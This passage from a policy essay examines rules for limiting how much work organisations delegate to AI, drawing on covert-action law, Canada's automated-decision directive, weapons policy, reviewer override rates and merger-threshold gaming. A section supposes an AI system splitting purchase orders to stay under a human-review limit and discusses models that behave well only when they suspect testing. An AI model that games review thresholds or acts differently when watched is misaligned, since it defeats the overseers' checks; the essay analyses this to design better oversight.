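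Enforcement is a bigger weakness in the proposal than gridlock. O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not granted. Agencies regularly report violations of that act, yet apparently no one has ever been prosecuted under it. The Justice Department would have to bring the cases, and prosecution is one of the proposed Protected Use Cases. Suppliers may be easier to deter than officials. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a company that helped one administration break the law could face charges under the next, unless the president had pardoned it.

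### Telling Congress without asking it

The law on covert action offers a faster model. Before a secret foreign operation, the president must find that it is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy objective and important to national security. The president must also inform selected members of Congress, generally in advance, who can object but do not vote. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) suggests similar treatment for high-risk AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

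The president would sign an "AI Determination" that describes the tool, names the agencies that may use it and concludes that it is necessary, lawful and worth the risk. Congressional committees would learn of it shortly afterwards and then receive reports of significant failures and changes. Deeks would require this for tools that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, or that could lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. The statute might also forbid uses likely to influence American politics or public opinion, a form of power that spending limits don't address.

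O'Keefe's and Deeks's plans would both cover an AI system that recommends prosecutions. Deeks's would let the system start work once the president had signed a determination, while O'Keefe's would require an act of Congress first. Deeks's plan suits tools that must stay secret or that an agency needs within days, and it makes one named person answerable. Deeks expects government lawyers to review each determination before it reaches the president, as they do for covert operations.

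But the default is permissive, and a requirement to report "significant changes" could miss slow growth. An intelligence tool that handles 3 per cent more of the analysis each month will double its share in about two years, though no single month's change seems significant. A numerical threshold would fix this, such as requiring a new determination each time the tool's decisions double. The number of determinations matters too, because a president can read five a year with some care, but hardly five hundred. Deeks would allow cabinet members to sign instead if the burden proved too great, but the further down the hierarchy the signer is, the closer they are to the people who want the tool.

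### Canada's four levels

Canada already requires more review when the stakes are higher. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department that wants to automate administrative decisions first completes a questionnaire about the system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects. The weighted answers produce a score, which places the project at one of four levels. The table gives the main requirements as they stood in 2024.

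| Level | Share of the maximum score | Experts who must review it | Who may take the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | None | The system | No special approval |
| 2 | 26–50% | At least one | The system | No special approval |
| 3 | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's top official |
| 4 | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

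Two features of the directive are worth copying. First, a department cannot lower a system's level by adding the safeguards the directive requires. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. Second, the directive also covers systems that only assist an official. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign off.

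The weakness is that departments score their own projects through the questionnaire, and up to level 3 the final approval also stays inside the department. Experts who conduct reviews under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* advise on a system that somebody else has already decided to build.

The levels also measure how much harm a decision could do, not how much a department has delegated. Fifty level-1 systems could run most of a department's routine work without an outside expert reviewing any of them. A rule against gradual accumulation would need to add them up and send the total for review.

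### Review inside a developer

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), published after two pauses in the company's training work that year, requires one review before a research model is released to staff and another before it is released to the public. It also introduces safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The review before staff use is valuable because a model can gain influence inside a company long before customers see it.

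The people who judge these reviews have usually worked for the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Reviewing a model at each stage also doesn't account for how much work is delegated to it. Once a model has cleared the review for staff use, researchers could let it plan a tenth of their experiments in March and nine-tenths by December without moving it to a new stage. A second trigger, tied to a measure such as the share of experiments that no person has checked, would prompt another review in this case.

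### Autonomous weapons

The US military has had a review rule for autonomous weapons since 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, applies its strictest controls to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

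The Pentagon seems to have rarely used the review in its first decade. Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were vaguer, and in 2023 the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop which weapons had been reviewed. The rule may also have discouraged harmless work. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an army colonel who was developing defences against drones and believed that the policy forbade uses it expressly exempts from review.

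The definition leaves much room for delegation to grow. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous, and only policy keeps a person in the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that people still apply the definition to drones and missiles, although software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike may soon make the decisive choice. A commander could hand over more and more of that work to software while every drone still counted as human-operated.

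In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Annual review could keep the definition up to date, but it also gives officials who find the rule inconvenient a yearly chance to loosen it. The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon to say by 26 June whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire.

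People also disagree about what the existing rule still requires. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some months later, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) treated that requirement as part of the directive. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop. In October, a report by Congress's watchdog found that military AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

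A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer rewrite it alone. It would also require records of how systems select targets, a database of failures and near misses, and a study of whether soldiers are losing essential skills. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon. Liang notes that the Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

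### When the delegator decides whether the rule applies

A required review is easy to avoid if those subject to it decide whether it applies. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias, but only if the tools "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. Just Security cites a Cornell University study of 391 employers in which fewer than 5 per cent had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

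Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

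The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add nominal human approval. If a bank's software rejects a loan and an employee clicks "confirm", the bank can say that a person decided. European regulators anticipated this in guidelines from 2018, which rule out token gestures and require that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023. A bank had refused a customer a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency, supplied a poor score. When the customer asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and gave only a general outline. It argued that it had only provided information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred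 the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that customers would otherwise have no remedy, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank, which had not calculated it, could not.

The judgment's test is what determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the decision. At the freight company, the system's ranking of job applicants could count as a decision in its own right if managers nearly always hire from the top of the list. The ruling would not cover the fuel orders, because Article 22 protects individuals and a diesel purchase is not a decision about anyone. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so each new case requires deciding how much influence is too much.

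In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. A company that relies on the contract exception must now show that automation is necessary, which regulators have read to mean that no less intrusive method would work. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Customers could still ask for human review afterwards. This would change the default for many contracts, since the automated decision would stand unless the customer knew and cared enough to challenge it.

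Britain has loosened its own version but defined solely automated decisions better. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of these decisions as long as people can contest them. It counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result.

### How often people change a decision

Whether officials' involvement is meaningful is partly an empirical question, and researchers have counted how often officials depart from a system's recommendations. The Polish figure below comes from *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). AlgorithmWatch reported the Catalan figure in 2021, the Eticas Foundation published the Spanish police figure in a 2022 audit, and the Associated Press reported the American figure in 2022.

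| System | What it assesses | How often officials departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | How much help an unemployed person should get | 0.58% |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend | 3.2% |
| VioGén, Spanish police | The danger to a victim of domestic violence | About 5% |
| Family screening tool, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | The risk to a child after a report of neglect | About 33% |

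The Polish clerks had the power to change a result, but they had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and tended to regard the computer as objective. The Allegheny staff were better able to form their own view, because they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the effects of a software fault that had shown some of them the wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

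Expertise alone does not protect reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

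Sometimes the time spent on a decision is enough to show whether a person really reviewed it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in batches that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file, though Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

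### Testing the reviewers

A low rate of changes does not by itself prove that reviewers are asleep, because the system may simply be good. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Then:

rate of changes = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose reviewers never overturn a correct decision, and they change 2 per cent of all decisions. The system might be wrong 2 per cent of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 20 per cent of the time, with reviewers catching one error in ten. The rate of changes is the same in both cases, so if a rule required reviewers to overturn some minimum share of decisions, they would only learn to overturn good ones.

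An auditor can measure c directly by planting errors. At the freight company, the auditor could slip forty false fuel orders into the batches over three months, after arranging for the payment provider to block them. If the manager stops only four, the measured catch rate is 10 per cent. With so few orders, the true rate could be from about 3 to 24 per cent, but even at 24 per cent the manager would be missing most of the errors.

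A limit on decisions per reviewer would give an earlier warning that approval was becoming nominal, using figures the company already has. If the system places 3,000 orders a week and a proper check takes three minutes, the company needs 150 hours of review a week, or about four full-time staff. One person working forty hours can spend only 48 seconds on each order. If orders double every six months and the number of reviewers stays the same, that falls to 12 seconds within a year.

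*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The freight company could apply the same rule by counting a signed batch as examined only if its reviewer has passed the planted-error test. Suppose 15 per cent of the company's spending has no signature and another 40 per cent is in batches signed by reviewers who failed the test. The company would then have to report 55 per cent as unexamined, and the freeze, which starts at 20 per cent, would already have begun.

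## How thresholds are gamed, and what counters it

A freight company that has to report 55 per cent of its spending as unexamined can get back under its 20 per cent line by hiring more reviewers, but it may find a cheaper way to do so. Gaming a threshold means meeting its letter while defeating its purpose, and it takes five main forms.

| Form | What the freight company could do |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Turn one $20,000 engine repair into five orders of $4,000, because a person has to check any order above $5,000 |
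| Stopping just short | Hold the unexamined share at 19.9 per cent for years |
| Moving to an unmeasured quantity | Let the system choose suppliers and negotiate contracts, while people place the orders |
| Relabelling | Call the system's orders "recommendations" and give them nominal approval |
| Weak measurement | Choose and pay an auditor who samples very few batches |

The threshold limits the share of unexamined spending as a proxy for lost control. The company could comply by holding that share at 19.9 per cent and still lose control as its last planners leave.

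### What companies did when a threshold moved

The best evidence on how organisations behave around a threshold comes from merger law, because Congress once made a large, sudden change to the threshold. Until 1976, rival companies in America could merge quietly and hope that officials would notice only when separating them was impractical. In one case, a gas company bought its only potential rival in a market, and the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to notify the government of mergers above a certain size.

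In February 2001, the size at which a merger had to be reported rose from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. A merger that harmed competition was still illegal at any size, and officials could still challenge it if they heard about it.

Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment, with data on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. It compared newly exempt deals, which were of a size that companies had to report before 2001 but not afterwards, with larger deals that had to be reported throughout. Within each group, it separated mergers between competitors (companies in the same industry) from all other mergers. If fear of an investigation had been holding rivals back, competitor mergers should have risen relative to other mergers after 2001, but only among the newly exempt deals. A boom or a slump would affect both groups, so it could not produce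 that pattern by itself.

The yearly averages below come from Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*. They leave out 2001 itself.

| Yearly average | Newly exempt, before | Newly exempt, after | Always reportable, before | Always reportable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |

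Officials kept investigating larger deals at nearly the old rate and almost stopped investigating the newly exempt ones. (The 12 is approximate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count of some investigations and doubled it to allow for the Federal Trade Commission, which shares the work.) Mergers of all kinds became less common after the boom of the late 1990s. But among newly exempt deals, mergers between competitors followed the same trend as other mergers until 2001, then became more common relative to them. No such gap opened among the larger deals.

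Wollmann puts the increase at about 324 competitor mergers a year, equal to a fifth of all newly exempt deals. The estimated rise is 25 per cent when the software industry is excluded, and 21 per cent when deals above $150 million are excluded. Over ten years, the extra mergers concentrated more than $50 billion of US output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

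Officials had blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change, so blocked deals cannot account for an increase of 324. The old rule had worked mostly by deterring companies from proposing mergers. A threshold on AI delegation could work the same way. A regulator who sees few crossings and fewer interventions might conclude that the threshold does nothing and raise it, when the threshold is what keeps those numbers low.

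### Whether the extra mergers did harm

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but argues that Wollmann had not shown any harm to competition. Industry codes are much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies with the same code may not be rivals. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the industry was at least a hundred times the size of the market affected. Firms might also have made more small deals because these had become cheaper and less uncertain, or because they feared that officials would mistakenly block harmless mergers. Blocked mergers were also too rare to show whether enforcement had weakened. Wollmann had conceded that the study could not weigh the drawbacks of the change against its benefits.

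A later study by Wollmann largely answers this. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* summarises the study, which covers American kidney dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week and use clinics near home, so a market may consist of two clinics worth $3–5 million each. If one buys the other, competition there ends, yet the deal is tiny by national standards. The government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality, which is reflected in patients' health.

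About 4,000 clinics changed hands, and companies had to report only around half of the purchases. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up clinics in nearly 90 per cent of cases. It almost never did so for purchases exempt from reporting, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that sharply increased concentration, the survival rate fell from 86 to 84 per cent and the hospitalisation rate rose from 64 to 68 per cent.

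Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened if companies had been required to report every purchase. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and the estimated cost to the agencies was $10 million. That cost excludes companies' compliance costs, which are part of what Stapp wanted counted. Wollmann suggests a short form for small deals to reduce those compliance costs.

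These results answer Stapp's objection about harm. They also answer his objection about markets, because the study measures competition between clinics that serve the same patients. But they cover only one industry, and its prices are unusual. Drugs seem to fit the pattern too. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that net prices rose by an average of 60 per cent after acquisitions below the reporting threshold, but hardly changed after the others. Hospitals fit it less well, since their prices appear to have risen about as much after reported mergers as after unreported ones. So there is a strong case that gaming a merger threshold can do serious harm, but it is still unclear whether it usually does.

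### Deals shaped to fit under the line

Wollmann's 324 extra mergers a year include deals that were small anyway. Some companies also shrink a deal to fit under the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the thresholds. The threshold has risen almost every year since 2005, in line with the economy, and the cluster of deals has moved with it. In two further checks, reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they found no cluster among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt, and none at the following year's threshold, which did not yet apply.

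A buyer can lower the official price by paying in other ways. These deals more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs, so the deal's current value is partly a matter of judgement. The buyer was also more likely to keep the target's chief executive and extend its directors' insurance. Buyers were more often direct competitors of the target, and retail prices rose afterwards.

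The yearly changes also helped the researchers by moving the threshold off a round number. Congress had set it at $50 million in 2001, and people like round prices. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in each of the narrow bands just above and below it, so an honest preference for round numbers would have hidden any gaming. Few people would settle on $101 million, the 2022 threshold, out of habit, so although an odd threshold is harder to remember, it makes deliberate pricing just below it easier to detect.

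The cluster of deals below the threshold disappears when an outsider measures their value. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no such cluster among targets whose shares trade on a stock exchange and so have a public price. For private targets, the buyer works out the value, within the limits of common practice. This is good evidence for taking measurement away from the party that would bear the consequences of crossing the threshold. However, independent measurement does not fix a badly placed threshold. Research spending, patents and investment still fell more after deals for listed targets that came in under the threshold than after comparable reported deals.

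Other deals go unreported because of how the law measures a company's size. For mid-sized mergers, the reporting requirement depends partly on the assets on the target's balance sheet, and accounting rules leave out most of the patents, brands and research that a company has developed itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, estimate that about 263 more deals a year would need reporting if these assets counted. More than half are between competitors. Most of those companies may have done nothing to avoid the rule, since an economy can shift towards assets the rule doesn't measure without anyone intending it. But some companies do avoid it deliberately. When a new accounting standard was about to put leases on balance sheets, which would push more companies over the threshold, the unreported share of deals rose by 50 per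 cent before the standard took effect. A new threshold on AI delegation could prompt a similar rush to delegate before it took effect, unless it also applied to whatever firms delegated after its announcement.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about mergers that fall below a reporting threshold. Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that law firms warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can alert officials to it. After 2001, mergers with undisclosed values grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to those with published values. Listed buyers still had to report their total cash spending on acquisitions each year, so Wollmann could work out many of the missing values by subtraction. Counting these deals more than doubled the estimate of the output that changed hands in unreported mergers between competitors. The Becker Friedman Institute describes related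 work on a rule requiring companies to tell investors about deals worth more than 10 per cent of their assets, which found that the share of mergers between competitors falls sharply at that threshold.

### An AI system that recognises its position

A company needs lawyers and a willing seller to bring a merger under the threshold, but an AI system that places 3,000 orders a week can easily compare every order with the limit. It can also evade the limit without any secret ambition. Suppose the freight company rewards its system for keeping trucks on the road, and orders above $5,000 wait two days for a person to check them. Smaller orders get trucks back sooner, so a system that learns from results may start splitting the large ones, and the managers may notice only that repairs have become quicker.

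Testing also becomes harder, because an AI model may behave well only while it is being tested. Merger officials never had to worry about this with companies. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

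That number alone doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real work, which it would need to do to behave well only when people are checking. A model can wonder whether it is being tested without reaching the right answer. The better measure is how much more often it suspects a test during tests than during real work. A model that suspected one 96 per cent of the time in both settings would have learned little about when it could safely misbehave.

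In Anthropic's own audits, researchers looked inside its models for signs that a model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. It might have made the model more careful than usual, which would make the audit results too favourable, or it might have made no important difference.

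A staged test is weak evidence about what an AI system does below a threshold. The merger figures show how much conduct can differ between places where people expect scrutiny and those where they don't. Fines alone won't close that gap, because an AI system has no money to pay them. The operator has to be fined, which gives it a reason to check whether the system is gaming the threshold without being told to.

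AI systems are easier to police in one way, because payment records already include every order, whereas Wollmann had to reconstruct hidden deals from annual accounts.

### Adding up the pieces

Aggregation rules are the natural answer to splitting. Under American merger law, a company that buys part of a target and later wants the rest must count both parts together. But this rule only adds up what a buyer takes from the same target, so a dialysis chain that buys ten clinics from ten different owners has made ten small deals, even if it ends up as the only provider in town. A rule against gradual accumulation has to add up what the buyer holds, whoever sold it.

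The freight company could add up all the orders its system sends to one supplier within any thirty days. The five repair orders would then count as $20,000, and a person would have to check them. The system could still place just under $5,000 of orders with each supplier every thirty days, or about $60,000 a year. With fifty suppliers, that comes to about $3 million a year, so the company would also need to track a yearly total across all of them.

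Wider rules catch more split orders but also flag more coincidences. If two depots happen to buy tyres from the same dealer in the same week, someone has to spend time confirming that they didn't split an order. Adding up orders across many companies that use the same model would also require a shared set of records, which would attract thieves.

### Banning avoidance in general

Lawmakers cannot list every trick, so they sometimes prohibit avoidance itself. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, for example, forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value, or their assets or sales, to escape notification. Wollmann presumed that the penalties for doing so would be very large. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart nevertheless found their 40 per cent excess, so the clause plainly did not prevent all gaming, though it may have prevented some.

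A rule against deliberately avoiding a threshold is hard to enforce because officials must prove the purpose. A buyer can have honest reasons for a low upfront price and a large earnout, so an official needs evidence to the contrary, such as a careless email. An AI system that drifted into splitting orders to stay under a limit might leave no such evidence, because nobody at the company intended it. A clause for AI systems would work better if it were based on the pattern of orders. If orders repeatedly fell just under the limit, the operator would have to give a commercial reason or treat them as one order.

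That shifts work onto honest operators, who would have to record their reasons without being sure which ones a court would accept. A bright line is supposed to remove this uncertainty. The clause is therefore better as a backup for cases an aggregation rule misses than as the main rule.

### Random audits below the line

Companies under a merger threshold know that officials will probably never look at them. Random audits remove that assurance. If gaming saves a company g a year, an audit reaches it with probability p and finds the gaming with probability q, and the penalty is F, then gaming does not pay when

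p × q × F > g

Suppose the freight company saves $50,000 a year in reviewers' wages by splitting repair orders. If auditors visit one company in twenty each year and detect gaming half of the time, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to make splitting unprofitable. Few legislatures would set it that high for this offence. Auditors could instead take a small sample from every company. If one order in ten is part of a split, a random sample of thirty will include at least one such order 96 per cent of the time. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance drops to 3 per cent, so auditors using small samples will probably catch frequent splitting but miss rare evasions, even large ones.

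Auditing random samples of finished work also reduces test awareness. If the auditor chooses orders after the system has placed them, the system has no test to recognise at the time. It could behave differently on the audited orders only by guessing which ones would be picked later. The auditor needs the payment provider's records for this, since a log written by the system itself may be incomplete.

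Audits take up auditors' time and involve some intrusion on innocent companies, but their main drawback is that they come late. In February 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose every acquisition of the past decade. Its report took 18 months and revealed more than 1,000 deals that the companies had never reported. Some of the acquired businesses had long since been absorbed. Similarly, if an audit finds after five years that the freight company has been splitting orders, the planners will already be gone. Frequent small audits are therefore better than rare thorough ones.

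Being examined once may have a lasting effect. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that investment and innovation suffered more after unreported mergers if the company had not yet been through a review. Companies that had been reviewed may differ from the others in other ways, but the finding suggests that auditing each heavy user of AI early on might improve its behaviour for some time afterwards.

### Several measures at once

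Using several measures makes it harder to avoid a threshold by shifting to an unmeasured quantity, provided that meeting any one measure is enough to trigger it. Some American merger tests instead require several conditions to be met together. In 2019 companies had to report a deal worth between $90 million and $359.9 million only if the target's assets or sales exceeded one level and the buyer's exceeded another. Each added condition gives companies another way to avoid reporting, because a deal that fails any one of them need not be reported. Germany and Austria added an alternative test in 2017, based on the deal's value. PYMNTS's *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany* explains that they had looked only at turnover and so missed purchases of valuable young companies with few sales. A deal that meets the new test must now be reported even if turnover is low.

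The most useful additional measure is one that rises when someone games the threshold. Splitting the engine repair into five orders makes each order smaller but increases the number of orders, so a company that tracks both will see a change. Likewise, if people start placing the orders while the system picks the suppliers, unexamined spending falls, but the share of suppliers chosen by the system rises.

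More measures mean more false alarms. If each of three independent measures wrongly flags 5 per cent of firms, about 14 per cent will trip at least one. Each measure also has to be hard to manipulate on its own, and the earnouts show that the value of a deal is easy to manipulate. Adding a measure need not cost much, though. Kepler, McClure and Stewart estimate that counting intangible assets would put 90 more mergers between rivals over the threshold each year and deter 23 of them, at a cost of 2.6 to 3.5 per cent of the annual antitrust enforcement budget.

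### Keeping part of the line secret

A company can't deliberately stop just below a threshold if it doesn't know where the threshold is. A regulator could announce that a review begins when unexamined spending reaches a level between 15 and 25 per cent, and randomly draw a secret figure in that range for each company. A company at 19.9 per cent, which would be safe under a public threshold of 20, would then have about an even chance of having crossed its own. To be certain of avoiding review, it would have to stay below 15 per cent.

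A cautious company would therefore treat the secret line as a public one at 15 per cent, while a bold one would gamble on the line being higher. AI systems might also make the line less secret over time. Each review gives a clue about where the line was, and if a thousand companies use the same model, a later version trained on their records could estimate the level roughly, which no single company could do from its own reviews.

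A secret threshold also removes the public signal that lets people object together, which is the greater loss. The drivers' union may learn that unexamined spending has reached 22 per cent and still not know whether it is time to object. Lenders and customers will be equally unsure, and each will wait for somebody else to act. A company cannot prove that it has kept to a limit it does not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator has quietly changed the limit at a minister's request.

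Courts can also object to this sort of uncertainty. In 2021 the European Commission began encouraging national authorities to send it mergers that fell below their own thresholds, so a merger under the threshold could still be reviewed. The EU's Court of Justice ended the practice in 2024 for authorities that had no power to review the merger themselves, partly because companies need to know in advance whose approval they must seek.

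A regulator can make a threshold public while keeping the details of the checks secret. Drivers, for example, know the speed limit but not where the police will be. Likewise, the freight company's 20 per cent threshold could stay public while the auditor keeps secret which orders it will sample and when. If a regulator wants a secret trigger for early inspections, it can record the figure in a document at the start of the year and publish the document's cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the figure but would no longer match if anyone altered the document. When the regulator publishes the document at the end of the year, anyone can check that the figure never changed.

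## How AI developers have relaxed their own thresholds

A company that wrote its own threshold can change it, whereas companies that keep a merger just under a reporting threshold have to work around a rule that Congress wrote. A threshold is relaxed when those entitled to change it raise, narrow, suspend or repeal it. Leading AI developers have been able to do this since 2023, when they began to publish safety frameworks built on if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous ability.

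These frameworks are the closest thing to a real-world test of AI tripwires, because developers set the thresholds in advance and some of the responses are expensive. But they concern dangerous capabilities, not accumulated power.

The test still carries over, because the people in charge face the same pressures. A developer that stops at a threshold loses sales while its rivals may continue, and it usually does the measuring itself. The freight company's directors would be in the same position when unexamined spending reached 20 per cent. Their payment records would be more exact than tests of a model's skill in biology, but they would also have more competitors. Thousands of freight companies could hardly agree to stop together, as a handful of leading developers might.

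### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3, for example, guards mainly against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

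Anthropic also hoped its thresholds would help companies and governments coordinate. It planned to apply the safeguards to its own models when it reached an important threshold, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and expected governments to see the danger and help by the time its models needed those levels.

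The policy has changed often since then. The table draws on the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of attacker that ASL-3 security has to stop |
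| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes tightened the policy, and most of the others are defensible individually. Before version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had skipped some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic disclosed these failures and judged the added risk minimal. It then doubled the interval between evaluations so that staff would not have to rush them. The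 change may well have produced better tests, but almost any developer that misses a deadline could give a similar reason for extending it.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The level that triggered ASL-3 did not change, but the required security became easier to deliver just as it fell due. Anyone who monitors only the level of a threshold will miss this kind of relaxation.

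### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because making a real weapon takes much more than textbook knowledge. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Slow measurement is a problem here too, because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

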